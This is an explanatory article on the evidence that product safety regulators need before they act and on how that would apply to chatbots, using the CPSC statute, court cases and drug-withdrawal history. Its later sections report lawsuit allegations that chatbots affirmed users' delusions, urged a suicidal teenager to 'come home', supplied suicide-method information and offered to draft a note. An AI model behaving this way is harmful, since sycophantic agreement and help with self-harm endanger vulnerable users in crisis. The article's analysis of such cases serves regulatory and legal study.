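# The evidence product safety regulators need before they act, and how it would apply to chatbots

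## What regulators must show before they act on a product

Regulators can respond to a dangerous product by requiring a warning label, setting a design standard, ordering a recall or banning the product. In the United States, the main agency for household goods is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972). Separate agencies deal with cars, medical devices, food and aircraft. Most consumer goods go on sale without prior approval, so the regulator usually gets involved after the first injuries and has to decide whether the evidence justifies action.

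The question of what regulators must show before they act now arises for chatbots, which are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general-purpose assistants. Others are companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. On Character.AI, for example, users talk to fictional characters. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of relatives. Much of the concern is about vulnerable users, people whose age, illness, crisis or dependence puts them at higher risk of harm. A regulator that wanted to respond would have to apply legal tests that legislators wrote mostly for physical goods.

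US consumer product law has three main levels of proof. A company must report a suspected hazard even if it has fairly little information. The Commission needs more evidence to order a recall, and much more still to issue a rule or a ban.

### The duty to report

Section 15 of the statute requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to inform the Commission immediately once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

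In its published interpretation of that duty, the CPSC tells firms not to wait for certainty or a serious injury before reporting. The duty can begin with the first piece of information a firm receives, such as a customer complaint, lawsuit, laboratory result, engineering data or epidemiological study. The Commission also treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation of its complaints would have revealed, so leaving them unread is no defence. Filing a report does not concede that anything is wrong with the product, and a firm can deny it in the same document.

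The CPSC counts more than broken parts as defects. One of its examples is a kite made of electrically conductive material, long enough to tangle in power lines while its owner stands on the ground. The kite has a design defect even though it was built as intended and the material adds to its beauty. Running shoes can be defective because of their marketing, if the maker promotes them for long distances and running that far in them injures tendons. A power tool with poor instructions is defective even if nobody has reported an injury, because foreseeable misuse (use the maker did not intend but could reasonably expect) could lead to one. A knife's sharpness is not a defect, because the knife needs it to cut.

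### Recalls

For a recall, the CPSC must determine that the product actually presents a substantial product hazard, not just that it could. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* defines such a hazard as either a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or a defect that creates such a risk because of its pattern, the number of defective units on the market, the severity of the danger or some other reason. The CPSC reads those reasons as alternatives, so any one of them can be enough, and even a single defective unit can suffice. When it judges severity, it considers the number of reported injuries, foreseeable misuse, and who is exposed, such as children, elderly people or disabled people.

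The company can insist on a formal hearing, where the agency's staff have to prove their case. If the Commission finds a hazard, it can order the company to stop sales, warn the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund its price. Few cases get that far. Most recalls are voluntary agreements reached without a judge weighing the evidence, and the company often admits no defect.

### Rules and bans

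A rule binds every maker of a type of product, including those whose products have hurt nobody, so Congress required the Commission to show more before issuing one. Under section 9, the Commission must first make findings on the degree and nature of the risk, roughly how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needs them, and how the rule would affect their usefulness, price and availability. It must then find that the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that it is the least burdensome rule that would adequately reduce the risk. To ban a product, the Commission must also find that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public.

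Congress added the cost and least-burden findings in 1981, and the Commission has issued few rules under this procedure since. Industry can also prevent a rule through a voluntary standard. If the standard already exists, would adequately reduce the risk and is likely to attract substantial compliance, the Commission has to end its rulemaking and rely on that standard.

Any company that the rule harms, and any consumer, can challenge it in a federal court of appeals within 60 days. The court may uphold the rule only if substantial evidence on the whole record supports the Commission's findings. Substantial evidence means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. In a case the Commission lost over warning signs on swimming pool slides, Judge Roney (1978) explained for the Fifth Circuit court of appeals why this standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Congress wanted closer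 scrutiny than courts usually give when they ask only whether an agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. A court has to consider the evidence against the agency as well as the evidence for it, and it gives more weight to technical studies that outsiders have had a chance to criticise. Each requirement in a rule also needs its own supporting evidence.

A few product categories are now exempt from this standard. They include toys and durable infant products, for which Congress has provided faster review under ordinary administrative law. This could matter for a chatbot inside a doll.

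### Imminent hazards

Under Section 12 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act*, the Commission can go straight to a federal district court when a product presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The judge can order a recall, a refund or a public warning, temporarily or permanently, and the government can seize the goods.

This route has fewer procedural requirements. The Commission can sue without first comparing costs with benefits, whether or not a rule covers the product. Once it has filed, it can also order the company to stop distribution without first holding a hearing, though it must withdraw the order if the judge finds no imminent hazard. The case may be no easier to prove, because government lawyers still have to persuade a judge that the danger is unreasonable, grave and imminent.

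### Severity, likelihood and burden

Most of these tests depend on whether a risk is "unreasonable", a word Congress left undefined. The definition that courts use comes from a dispute about bicycles. In Forester v. CPSC (1977) a cyclist, John Forester, attacked sixteen provisions of a federal bicycle regulation before the D.C. Circuit court of appeals. The judges borrowed a balancing test from accident law. The Commission may regulate when the severity of the possible injury, factored by its likelihood, outweighs the harm that the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers:

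severity × likelihood > burden

Judge Learned Hand used a similar idea in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge had been negligent. Forester arose under an older statute, the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, and Roney applied the Forester test to the consumer product statute a year later.

Nobody in Forester put numbers on any of the formula's three terms, so the court's rulings on particular provisions are more informative than the formula. The court upheld a requirement to cap cable ends, which can fray and prick people's fingers during maintenance. The injury is trivial, but a cap costs very little and doesn't affect the ride. The court sent back a broad restriction on protruding parts. The Commission had figures showing that 85% of bicycle injuries were cuts, bruises, scrapes and fractures, but roughly the same would be expected from falls in general, and it had not studied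 how useful the forbidden parts were. The court also sent back a minimum handlebar width of 14 inches, because no accident data in the record linked narrower bars to accidents.

The same judges refused to require a precise count of injuries. They let the Commission require strong drive chains, even though broken chains were not a problem at the time, because the industry already built chains to that strength and a chain that failed could plainly hurt someone. An agency can therefore act before injuries occur, provided that it can explain how they would happen and the remedy is cheap.

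A Senate committee report on the 1972 legislation uses knives as an example, which Roney repeats. A sharp kitchen knife may pose a reasonable risk because dulling the blade would make it useless. The same blade in a child's cutlery set may pose an unreasonable risk, because a child is more likely to get cut and a child's knife loses little by being blunt. In this sense, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on both the product and its users, so a regulator could consistently find a product acceptable for adults and unacceptable for twelve-year-olds.

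Roney adds two qualifications. The regulation has to work. A House committee had written that no standard should impose costs without reasonable assurance that injuries would become rarer or milder. Put strictly, then, the left side of the inequality should hold only the risk that the regulation would remove:

severity × (likelihood without the rule − likelihood with it) > burden

This assumes that the rule leaves the severity of each injury unchanged. A rule that changes neither likelihood nor severity fails, however terrible the injury is. The case for intervention also weakens if people have accurate information about a danger and accept it anyway, because their choice may well be reasonable. That argument is much less convincing for a child or someone in a mental health crisis.

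### How other regulators draw the line

In the US, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 covers vehicles, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices, and the Federal Trade Commission Act covers business practices. In the European Union, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. Canada passed its own Consumer Product Safety Act in 2010. The table gives the main test under each law.

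| Field and regulator | What the regulator must show | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicles: National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | A safety defect, meaning one that poses an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident | The agency, if the maker contests a recall in court |
| US medical devices: Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | For a ban on safety grounds, an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury that new labelling cannot correct | The FDA for a ban; the maker for approval of high-risk devices before sale |
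| US unfair practices: Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Actual or likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The FTC |
| EU products: national market surveillance authorities | For rapid action, a serious risk, judged by a risk assessment of normal and foreseeable use | The authority must give its grounds; the maker must keep its own risk analysis on file |
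| Canadian products: the Minister of Health | A danger to human health or safety, meaning an unreasonable hazard, existing or potential, from normal or foreseeable use | The minister, who needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists |

Canada probably requires the least evidence from its regulator, which needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a product poses a hazard, and the hazard may be only potential. In another field of law, Canada's Supreme Court has interpreted that phrase as more than suspicion but less than the balance of probabilities. EU law also favours acting on limited evidence, since it tells authorities to take account of the precautionary principle.

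US vehicle law requires less proof from the regulator than its wording suggests. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, the D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation. The government can rely on the part's performance record and need not identify the engineering fault behind the failures. A similar rule for chatbots would spare the regulator an investigation it might never finish, because even a chatbot's developers often cannot explain why it produced a given sentence. Rare failures can also justify action. Roney cites a Cadillac steering defect whose risk a court found unreasonable even though it was remote, in a setting where the remedy promised to eliminate the danger entirely.

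The FTC's test closely resembles the Forester formula, but it makes the consumer's ability to avoid the injury a separate condition. It is also the only test in the table that does not require a product. It covers acts and practices in commerce, including services.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Everywhere else, the regulator has to establish that its statute covers chatbots. For the Commission, that depends on whether a chatbot is an "article", a term the *Consumer Product Safety Act* does not define. The Act defines a consumer product as any "article", or component part of one, that someone produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use, consumption or enjoyment, in a household, in a school, in recreation "or otherwise".

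Some of the statute's language supports covering chatbots. A product can be covered if it is distributed but not sold, so a free app is not excluded merely because it is free. Much chatbot use takes place in homes and schools, which are among the settings the statute names. The statute's long list of exclusions includes tobacco, pesticides, aircraft, boats, drugs and food, but not software. "Risk of injury" includes a risk of death or serious illness, and the product does not have to touch anybody.

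The better reading is probably still that the statute does not cover chatbots, at least those that people reach through a browser or a phone app. "Article" ordinarily means a physical thing. In 2015 another federal appeals court, in ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission, gave the word that meaning in the tariff statute and so excluded digital files sent over the internet. The remedies in the product safety statute, such as seizure, replacement with an equivalent item, and notice to everyone who stores or transports the product, also fit physical goods best. A court could apply them to chatbots by treating an update as a repair and the withdrawal of a model as a recall, but the Commission would have to argue for that reading in the same case in which it had to prove the harm. If a chatbot that its maker promotes as treatment for an illness is legally a medical device, it falls under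 the FDA instead, because the definition of a consumer product excludes medical devices.

CPSC staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute directs or authorises the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that consumer products with AI built into them fall within its existing authority. That authority therefore covers a talking toy, but the staff did not say that it covers a free-standing program, and the Commission neither reviewed nor accepted the report. The staff proposed sensible steps for investigators: screen a product for AI components, assess what those components do, analyse how people might foreseeably interact with them, and find out whether the product changes as it learns. Investigators would not need the last step for a simple product such as a kite. Speakers at a forum the agency held that March had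 warned that a product which adapts to its owner is hard to evaluate after an incident, because it may no longer behave as it did when the incident happened.

European law comes closer to treating software as a product, but does not fully settle the question. The General Product Safety Regulation applies to any "item", including one that consumers receive as part of a service. Its definition does not name software, but its list of features to assess includes a product's evolving, learning and predictive functions. The EU's AI Act describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems related to products that fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The new Product Liability Directive names software as a product, counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It governs compensation, so an injured user can rely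 on it in a lawsuit, but it does not give regulators the power to order a recall. Legislators can also avoid the question of whether software is a product by writing rules specifically for chatbots, as in California's Adam's Law.

The most direct US court ruling so far on whether a chatbot app is a product came from a private lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her teenage son Sewell died by suicide following extensive conversations with the app's characters. The company argued that product liability law could not apply because its app was a service. In May 2025, federal district judge Anne Conway in Orlando rejected that argument in part.

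In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Judge Conway distinguished the app from the words in it. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and expression as products; one had dismissed a claim that a video game led a player to stab the plaintiff's son. But a Florida court had found Lyft's ride-hailing app to be a product in a case alleging that the app itself distracted a driver. Conway treated Garcia's design complaints like the one against Lyft. According to Garcia's complaint, the app did not verify ages, gave users no way to report problems or screen out indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from the app's design. She also declined, at that stage, to hold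 that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, which left the company free to raise that defence again later.

This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lawyers have read it differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says it confirms that courts are extending their design-focused analysis from social media to stand-alone AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open. Conway's wording fits the Chambers reading better, since she called the app a product for those claims. Mondaq also reports that the parties settled before the court decided whether any defect existed and whether it caused the death. The legal scholar Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*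 that early wins like this one might be false hope for plaintiffs, or plaintiffs' lawyers might end up extinguishing the AI industry.

Later events have not settled the matter. In K.G.M., a California case about social media, the plaintiffs won on negligence, but the court decided that the platforms were not products and kept the product liability claims from the jury. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that other California courts have ruled differently on that question. It argues that judges should decide it as a matter of policy, because they developed product liability to meet the needs of each era. That argument is reasonable for judge-made law, but it is less useful to a federal agency, which cannot expand the word "article" on its own authority.

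California's courts will have more chances to rule. The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, and they blame rushed testing and a "sycophantic design", one that inclines the system to agree with its user. In Raine v. OpenAI, one of the best-known suits, no court had ruled on duty, defect or causation by early 2026. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the dispute reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* was about a parallel case in state court, not product status. The plaintiffs' firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

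None of these rulings binds the CPSC, because "product" in state liability law and "consumer product" in the federal statute are separate terms. The rulings could still influence the agency, which considers product liability case law, among other factors, when it decides whether a risk amounts to a defect. When it judges whether a company should have reported, it also gives considerable weight to a court or jury finding that a product caused a serious injury or death. A settlement such as Garcia's produces no such finding.

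### The Commission's present capacity

For about a year the Commission could not hold a vote, which limited its ability to use its legal authority. In May 2025 President Trump removed three of its five members. The Consumer Product Safety Act allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the litigation continued. By late August only Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, remained.

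The statute sets the normal quorum at three. Two members are enough only when vacancies have left three in office, or for six months after a vacancy has cut the number to two. Without a quorum, staff can still take in company reports and negotiate voluntary recalls, but only the Commission can issue a rule, a ban or a contested recall order. Karen Sessions took office on 19 August 2026 and Brien Lorenze on 8 September, which brought the membership to three and restored the quorum.

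Accounts of the agency's condition differ sharply. In the CPSC's announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), Feldman spoke of "unprecedented enforcement results" and of modernised technology and operations, but gave no figures. Two months later, Consumer Reports' investigation *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) described unsafe products flooding the US market, more than a year of cuts, and former staff members' fears that the agency is weaker than ever.

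Neither account is neutral, since Feldman was praising his own record and former employees may resent the cuts, but both could be true. An agency can carry out many recalls for familiar hazards, such as furniture that tips over, while losing the people who would investigate unfamiliar ones. A chatbot case would need those investigators, and CPSC staff had already called the agency's AI capabilities "nascent" in 2021, well before the cuts.

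## Single deaths and small clusters of cases

A case report documents harm to one person who used a product. It is sometimes enough to establish whether the product causes the injury, but not how common the injury is. Regulators have occasionally recalled or banned products on little more evidence than this.

Under section 1115.12 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a single defective unit can be enough for the CPSC to act if the possible injury is serious or likely to occur. A few defective units are ordinarily not enough if the possible injury is minor and unlikely.

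The rule is based on the number of defective products rather than the number of people hurt. A company that finds one crib with a weak joint may have to report it even if no child has slept in it. A death in a crib does not by itself prove that the crib was defective. The number of units hardly matters for a chatbot, because everyone who uses a given version is talking to the same model and is exposed to any defect in it. The argument would therefore be about whether there is a defect and how badly it can hurt people.

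The Commission is particularly strict about deaths. A firm must report information indicating that a defect caused, may have caused or could cause a death or "grievous bodily injury", unless it has investigated and concluded that the information is not reportable. Incidents abroad count too. Grievous injuries include amputations, severe burns and anything likely to require a long stay in hospital. The list has no psychiatric examples, though a long psychiatric admission would arguably qualify. The Commission treats the firm as informed once any employee who could be expected to understand the information receives it. At an AI company covered by the rule, that employee might be a safety reviewer reading a single flagged conversation.

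Manufacturers have a separate duty to report certain lawsuits. The Commission expects them to report a hazard long before a case settles or reaches judgment, since they usually have the relevant information that early.

### Investigating a case

Medical examiners and coroners can report deaths involving consumer products to the CPSC through the agency's alert scheme. Staff choose some of these deaths, and some injuries reported by other routes, for in-depth investigation. An investigator interviews relatives and witnesses, gathers police and medical records, photographs the scene and examines the product if it is still there. The investigator's file sets out the sequence of events, which engineers can then try to reproduce.

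Coroners in England and Wales go further and reach a public conclusion about how someone died. In 2022 the coroner Andrew Walker concluded that Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a large amount of self-harm material on social media, died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He also found that the content had contributed more than minimally to her death. He treated the depression and the content as joint causes, and his conclusion is probably the closest existing model for an official finding about a chatbot.

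Reconstructing events is easier than deciding whether the product caused the harm. Drug safety specialists have the most practice at this, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) describes the clues they look for in an individual patient. First, the harm has to follow the exposure after an interval that makes sense, so a drug that leaves the body within hours is not a plausible cause of an illness that starts several weeks later. A known mechanism also strengthens the case, but a drug without one may still do harm by a route nobody has discovered. Suspicion rises if other drugs of the same class cause the same injury.

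The strongest clue that a drug caused a harm is a positive re-challenge, in which the harm stops when the patient stops taking the drug and comes back when the patient restarts it. Improvement after stopping is weaker evidence on its own, because many illnesses come and go. If doctors treat the patient at the same time, nobody can say whether the treatment or stopping the drug brought the improvement. Re-challenge is impossible after a suicide, but an investigator could still ask whether the person's condition had improved during earlier breaks from the product.

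Assessors then look for other causes. Hammad and colleagues warn against counting an effect of the drug as a rival explanation. For example, high blood pressure is a well-known cause of heart attacks, but it isn't a rival explanation for a patient's heart attack if the drug raised the patient's blood pressure. The same problem arises with sleep loss in chatbot cases. Sleep loss can bring on psychosis by itself, but a person who stays up all night talking to a chatbot may have lost the sleep because of the chatbot.

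Assessors have no agreed way to combine the clues. Expert judgment is the most common method, and assessors with similar training often disagree. They generally call a case "possible" when the timing fits but an existing illness could also explain the outcome, and "probable" only when another explanation is unlikely.

### The Peloton Tread+

In March 2021 Peloton, an exercise equipment company, disclosed that a child had died in an accident with its Tread+ treadmill. On 17 April the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told owners with small children or pets to stop using the machine. By then it knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and had several reports of the treadmill trapping children or pulling them under its rear roller, according to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021).

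Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". It argued that the treadmill was safe for anyone who followed the instructions, was not for children under 16, and met the applicable safety standards. But the Commission had already pointed out that at least one incident had apparently happened while a parent was running, so locking the machine after use would not have prevented it.

Eighteen days after the warning, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills. By then it had received 72 reports of the machine pulling people, pets or objects underneath, 29 of them involving injuries to children. In the joint announcement (CPSC, 2021), Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised and said the company had been wrong in its first response to the recall request.

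The delay had started much earlier, when reports began to reach Peloton in December 2018. The company later agreed to pay $19,065,000 to settle charges that it had failed to report them immediately and had kept distributing recalled machines. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) lists more than 150 incidents at the time of the company's report, with one death and 13 injuries. Those figures don't match the recall notice, and the agency does not explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the case for a recall, because the agency had released a video demonstrating the hazard, and nobody needed an accurate count to see it.

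### Lawn darts

Lawn darts were weighted darts about a foot long that players threw at a target on the grass. After a seven-year-old girl died in April 1987, CPSC's warning *Lawn Darts Can Cause Serious or Fatal Head Injuries and Death* mentioned only one other known death, of a four-year-old boy in 1970. By the time CPSC banned the darts in 1988, it had records of a third death, of a 13-year-old. Makers were selling between 1 and 1.5 million of the darts a year.

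Three deaths in eighteen years is a very low rate for a popular toy, so the Commission's findings (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) depend heavily on a physical explanation. The dart's weight, narrow shaft and speed combine with the thinness of a child's skull to produce a puncture. The tip does not look sharp, so parents could not be expected to see the danger. The Commission concluded that every lawn dart could cause such a puncture in foreseeable use or misuse.

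Commission staff also estimated that emergency rooms treated about 670 lawn dart injuries a year, more than half of them to the head, face, eye or ear, and that about 25 of the victims needed admission. An earlier ban, which exempted some sales to adults, had failed to keep the darts away from children. In the 25 injury reports that identified who was using the darts, children were playing with them. The Commission considered better labels but rejected them for that reason.

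Under the Forester test, the likelihood of injury was tiny and the severity about as high as possible, but the burden of a ban was close to nothing, because families could play other games. The Commission voted 2–0 for the ban, with one abstention, a year after opening the proceeding. Congress had passed its own ban on 21 October, as CPSC (1988) noted when announcing the vote, so the agency took little political risk.

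### Eight cancers and one drug

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Its harm went unnoticed for years. Between 1966 and 1969, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital saw seven young women with a vaginal cancer that the hospital had never recorded in a woman under 50. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, one patient's mother mentioned taking DES during her pregnancy and wondered whether it was linked to the illness.

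Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) tested the idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. They added an eighth patient from elsewhere and matched each patient with four healthy women born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all forty mothers about drugs, bleeding, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES. According to the paper's abstract, none of the 32 comparison mothers had, but UChicago Medicine puts the number at one.

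The discrepancy makes little difference. If seven of the forty mothers took DES and it had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that all seven would turn out to be mothers of the eight patients is

8 ÷ 18,643,560, or about 1 in 2.3 million.

With one exposed mother in the comparison group, the chance of a split at least that lopsided is still only about 1 in 300,000.

The researchers cautioned that doctors had often prescribed DES because of bleeding or earlier miscarriages, so those problems might have caused the cancer. Hospital records for 675 women treated with DES turned up only one case, which suggested that most exposed daughters would never get it. The researchers asked for more patient data and animal experiments but still concluded that doctors should stop giving the drug to pregnant women. The FDA warned physicians against it the same year. The CDC, the US public health agency,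 estimates that 5 to 10 million pregnant women and their children had been exposed by then.

### Why so few cases were enough

A few cases suffice when the injury hardly ever happens without the product, as with DES, or when people can see how the product does the damage, as with the treadmill and the darts. Either way, coincidence stops being a serious explanation. For a group of cases the reasoning looks like this:

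share of cases due to the product ≈ 1 − (cases expected anyway ÷ cases observed)

Suppose doctors would expect 0.1 cases of a rare cancer among a drug's users and they find eight. The drug probably accounts for about 99% of them. If they would expect 1,000 cases of a common illness and find 1,010, the drug's share by the same calculation would be about 1%, and chance alone could easily produce the ten extra cases. Even detailed records of all 1,010 cases wouldn't show which ones the drug caused, unless something about the cases themselves pointed to it.

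Drug regulators have often acted on individual cases. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 330 products (71%), that evidence was at the level of case reports, a category that included case series and some small comparative studies. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 withdrawals. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows a similar pattern for 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, with only eight decisions based on randomised comparisons.

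This is a good precedent for acting on cases, but it has limits. The share has fallen steeply, from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those of the 1990s and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the last figure covers just 26 drugs. Regulators often disagreed about the same product, and 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country. The review also covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out alarming case reports that turned out to be coincidences and can't show how often case reports are right. Withdrawals were also slow. The median gap between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960.

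### The chatbot deaths

Suicide is not rare enough, among teenagers or anyone else, for a regulator to treat a handful of deaths among chatbot users as Herbst treated eight cancers. To persuade a regulator, the cases have to show how the harm came about.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in her complaint that he had started using Character.AI the previous year, become deeply attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*, withdrawn from ordinary life and told the character about suicidal thoughts. She alleged that in their last exchange it urged him to come home to it. The company said it was heartbroken, pointed to new safety measures including a pop-up referring users to a crisis line, and contested liability. The New York Times reported two facts that complicate the story: the character had objected to his talk of suicide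 in an earlier conversation, and a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder some months before he died. The parties settled, so neither side's account was tested at trial.

There is more evidence about Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named Adam's Law. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, offered to help draft a note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might notice. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that the conversations continued.

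OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had told it about a change in a medication that carried a warning about suicidal thinking. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid bypassing safety measures. The last point resembles Peloton's argument that its treadmill was not for children. It may help in a private lawsuit, but a product safety regulator would ask whether the company could have foreseen a teenager using ChatGPT in that way. The argument about earlier illness is stronger because it concerns causation, though neither side's account is an official finding.

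In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on the same day. Four concerned the suicides of people aged 17 to 48, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental health crisis. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. The following month the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued over her killing by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then took his own life. The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid belief that she was spying on him. His mental health crises had begun years earlier.

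In several of these cases, a vulnerable user reportedly talked to a chatbot for months, and its replies went along with what the user already believed or planned. Some of this resemblance will come from how the cases were found, because many reached the public through the same few law firms and newspapers, which had looked for cases like the ones they already had.

### Is "AI psychosis" a distinct condition?

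Clinicians have published a small number of case reports that did not start with a lawsuit. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) draws on these and on press accounts to describe a typical course. Someone begins with everyday use and gradually develops unusual beliefs, which the chatbot's replies affirm and elaborate. The beliefs tend to be that the person has had a spiritual awakening, that the AI is conscious or divine, or that it returns their love. Hallucinations are rare in these accounts, as is the disordered speech often seen in other psychotic illnesses.

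*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025), one of the most detailed reports, shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. It describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs contained repeated encouragement, including the words in the title. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted a prescribed stimulant and continued her immersive chatbot use.

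This comes close to a positive re-challenge, but several things changed together both times. Stimulants can also cause psychosis, she had been short of sleep before the first episode, and stopping an antipsychotic can lead to relapse by itself. A careful assessor would probably call the chatbot a possible cause of her illness and a fairly clear influence on what she believed while she was ill.

Experts disagree about whether such patients have a new condition. Au Yeung and colleagues see practical advantages in recognising one. Doctors would know to ask about chatbot use, researchers could count cases using a common definition, and companies would find the harm harder to ignore. The illness also looks somewhat different from established disorders. People have long had delusions about technology, but earlier technology did not help shape what they believed. The closest older concept is *folie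 à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion.

The same paper also sets out the case against the label "AI psychosis". Existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, may already fit these patients, with the chatbot recorded as a source of stress. The label implies a causal link that nobody has established. It could also obscure other problems, including mania, emotional dependence and worsening eating disorders. And it may change the experiences it describes, because people can learn from the news, or from a chatbot, to understand their own experiences in those terms.

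The argument matters to regulators because in the DES case, Herbst needed only eight patients, as their disease was so distinctive. If chatbots produced an illness that doctors almost never saw otherwise, a few dozen well-documented patients might be enough to establish the cause. The evidence does not yet show that chatbots produce such an illness. The description of chatbot-related psychosis is based on published accounts, with some features added from clinical thinking, and is explicitly not meant as diagnostic criteria. It also leaves open whether a chatbot can trigger psychosis in someone with no psychiatric history.

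Some of the best-known cases may not be psychosis. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter and one of the November 2025 plaintiffs, spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical theory. He gave up the belief after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false. The standard US psychiatric definition of a delusion is a fixed belief that conflicting evidence does not change. Because Brooks changed his mind, his case is a doubtful example of psychosis, but it is a fairly good example of a chatbot misleading a person with no known illness.

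### What a transcript can prove

Investigators of accidents involving ordinary products usually work from damage to the product and the memories of people in shock, because they rarely have a recording. A chatbot often leaves a complete, timestamped record of the conversation. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure logging of this kind to an aircraft's flight recorder.

A transcript is better evidence on several of the causation criteria than drug assessors usually get. It records the timing to the minute and the length and frequency of use. It can show whether the user mentioned suicide before the chatbot did, how the replies changed over the months, and whether the company's safety systems flagged anything. It also shows part of the mechanism. If a teenager describes a suicide plan and the reply helps with it, the transcript is enough to establish that the product did something dangerous,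 without a statistical study.

Full chat histories can be hard to obtain because the company may hold the only complete copy, and each side has reasons to quote selectively. OpenAI said the Raines' complaint used portions of the chats that needed more context, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Adams's estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the complete history of Soelberg's conversations. A regulator with the power to demand records could resolve such disputes, and should insist on the whole history, including any surviving deleted chats and anything the system had stored about the user.

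Even a full transcript reveals illness, medication and family trouble only if the user chose to mention them, so an investigator still needs medical records and interviews. People also use chatbots to write fiction, test limits and say things they don't mean. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that users shape a chatbot's replies, which then shape the users. A very dark conversation, or a record of steady decline over several months, may therefore reflect a chatbot that made someone worse, or someone already very ill whose messages drew out dark replies.

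The most important thing missing from a single transcript, however long, is evidence of what would have happened if the chatbot had responded differently. Adam Raine might have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or alerted someone. He might instead have looked for the same information elsewhere, or found less encouragement to talk to anyone.

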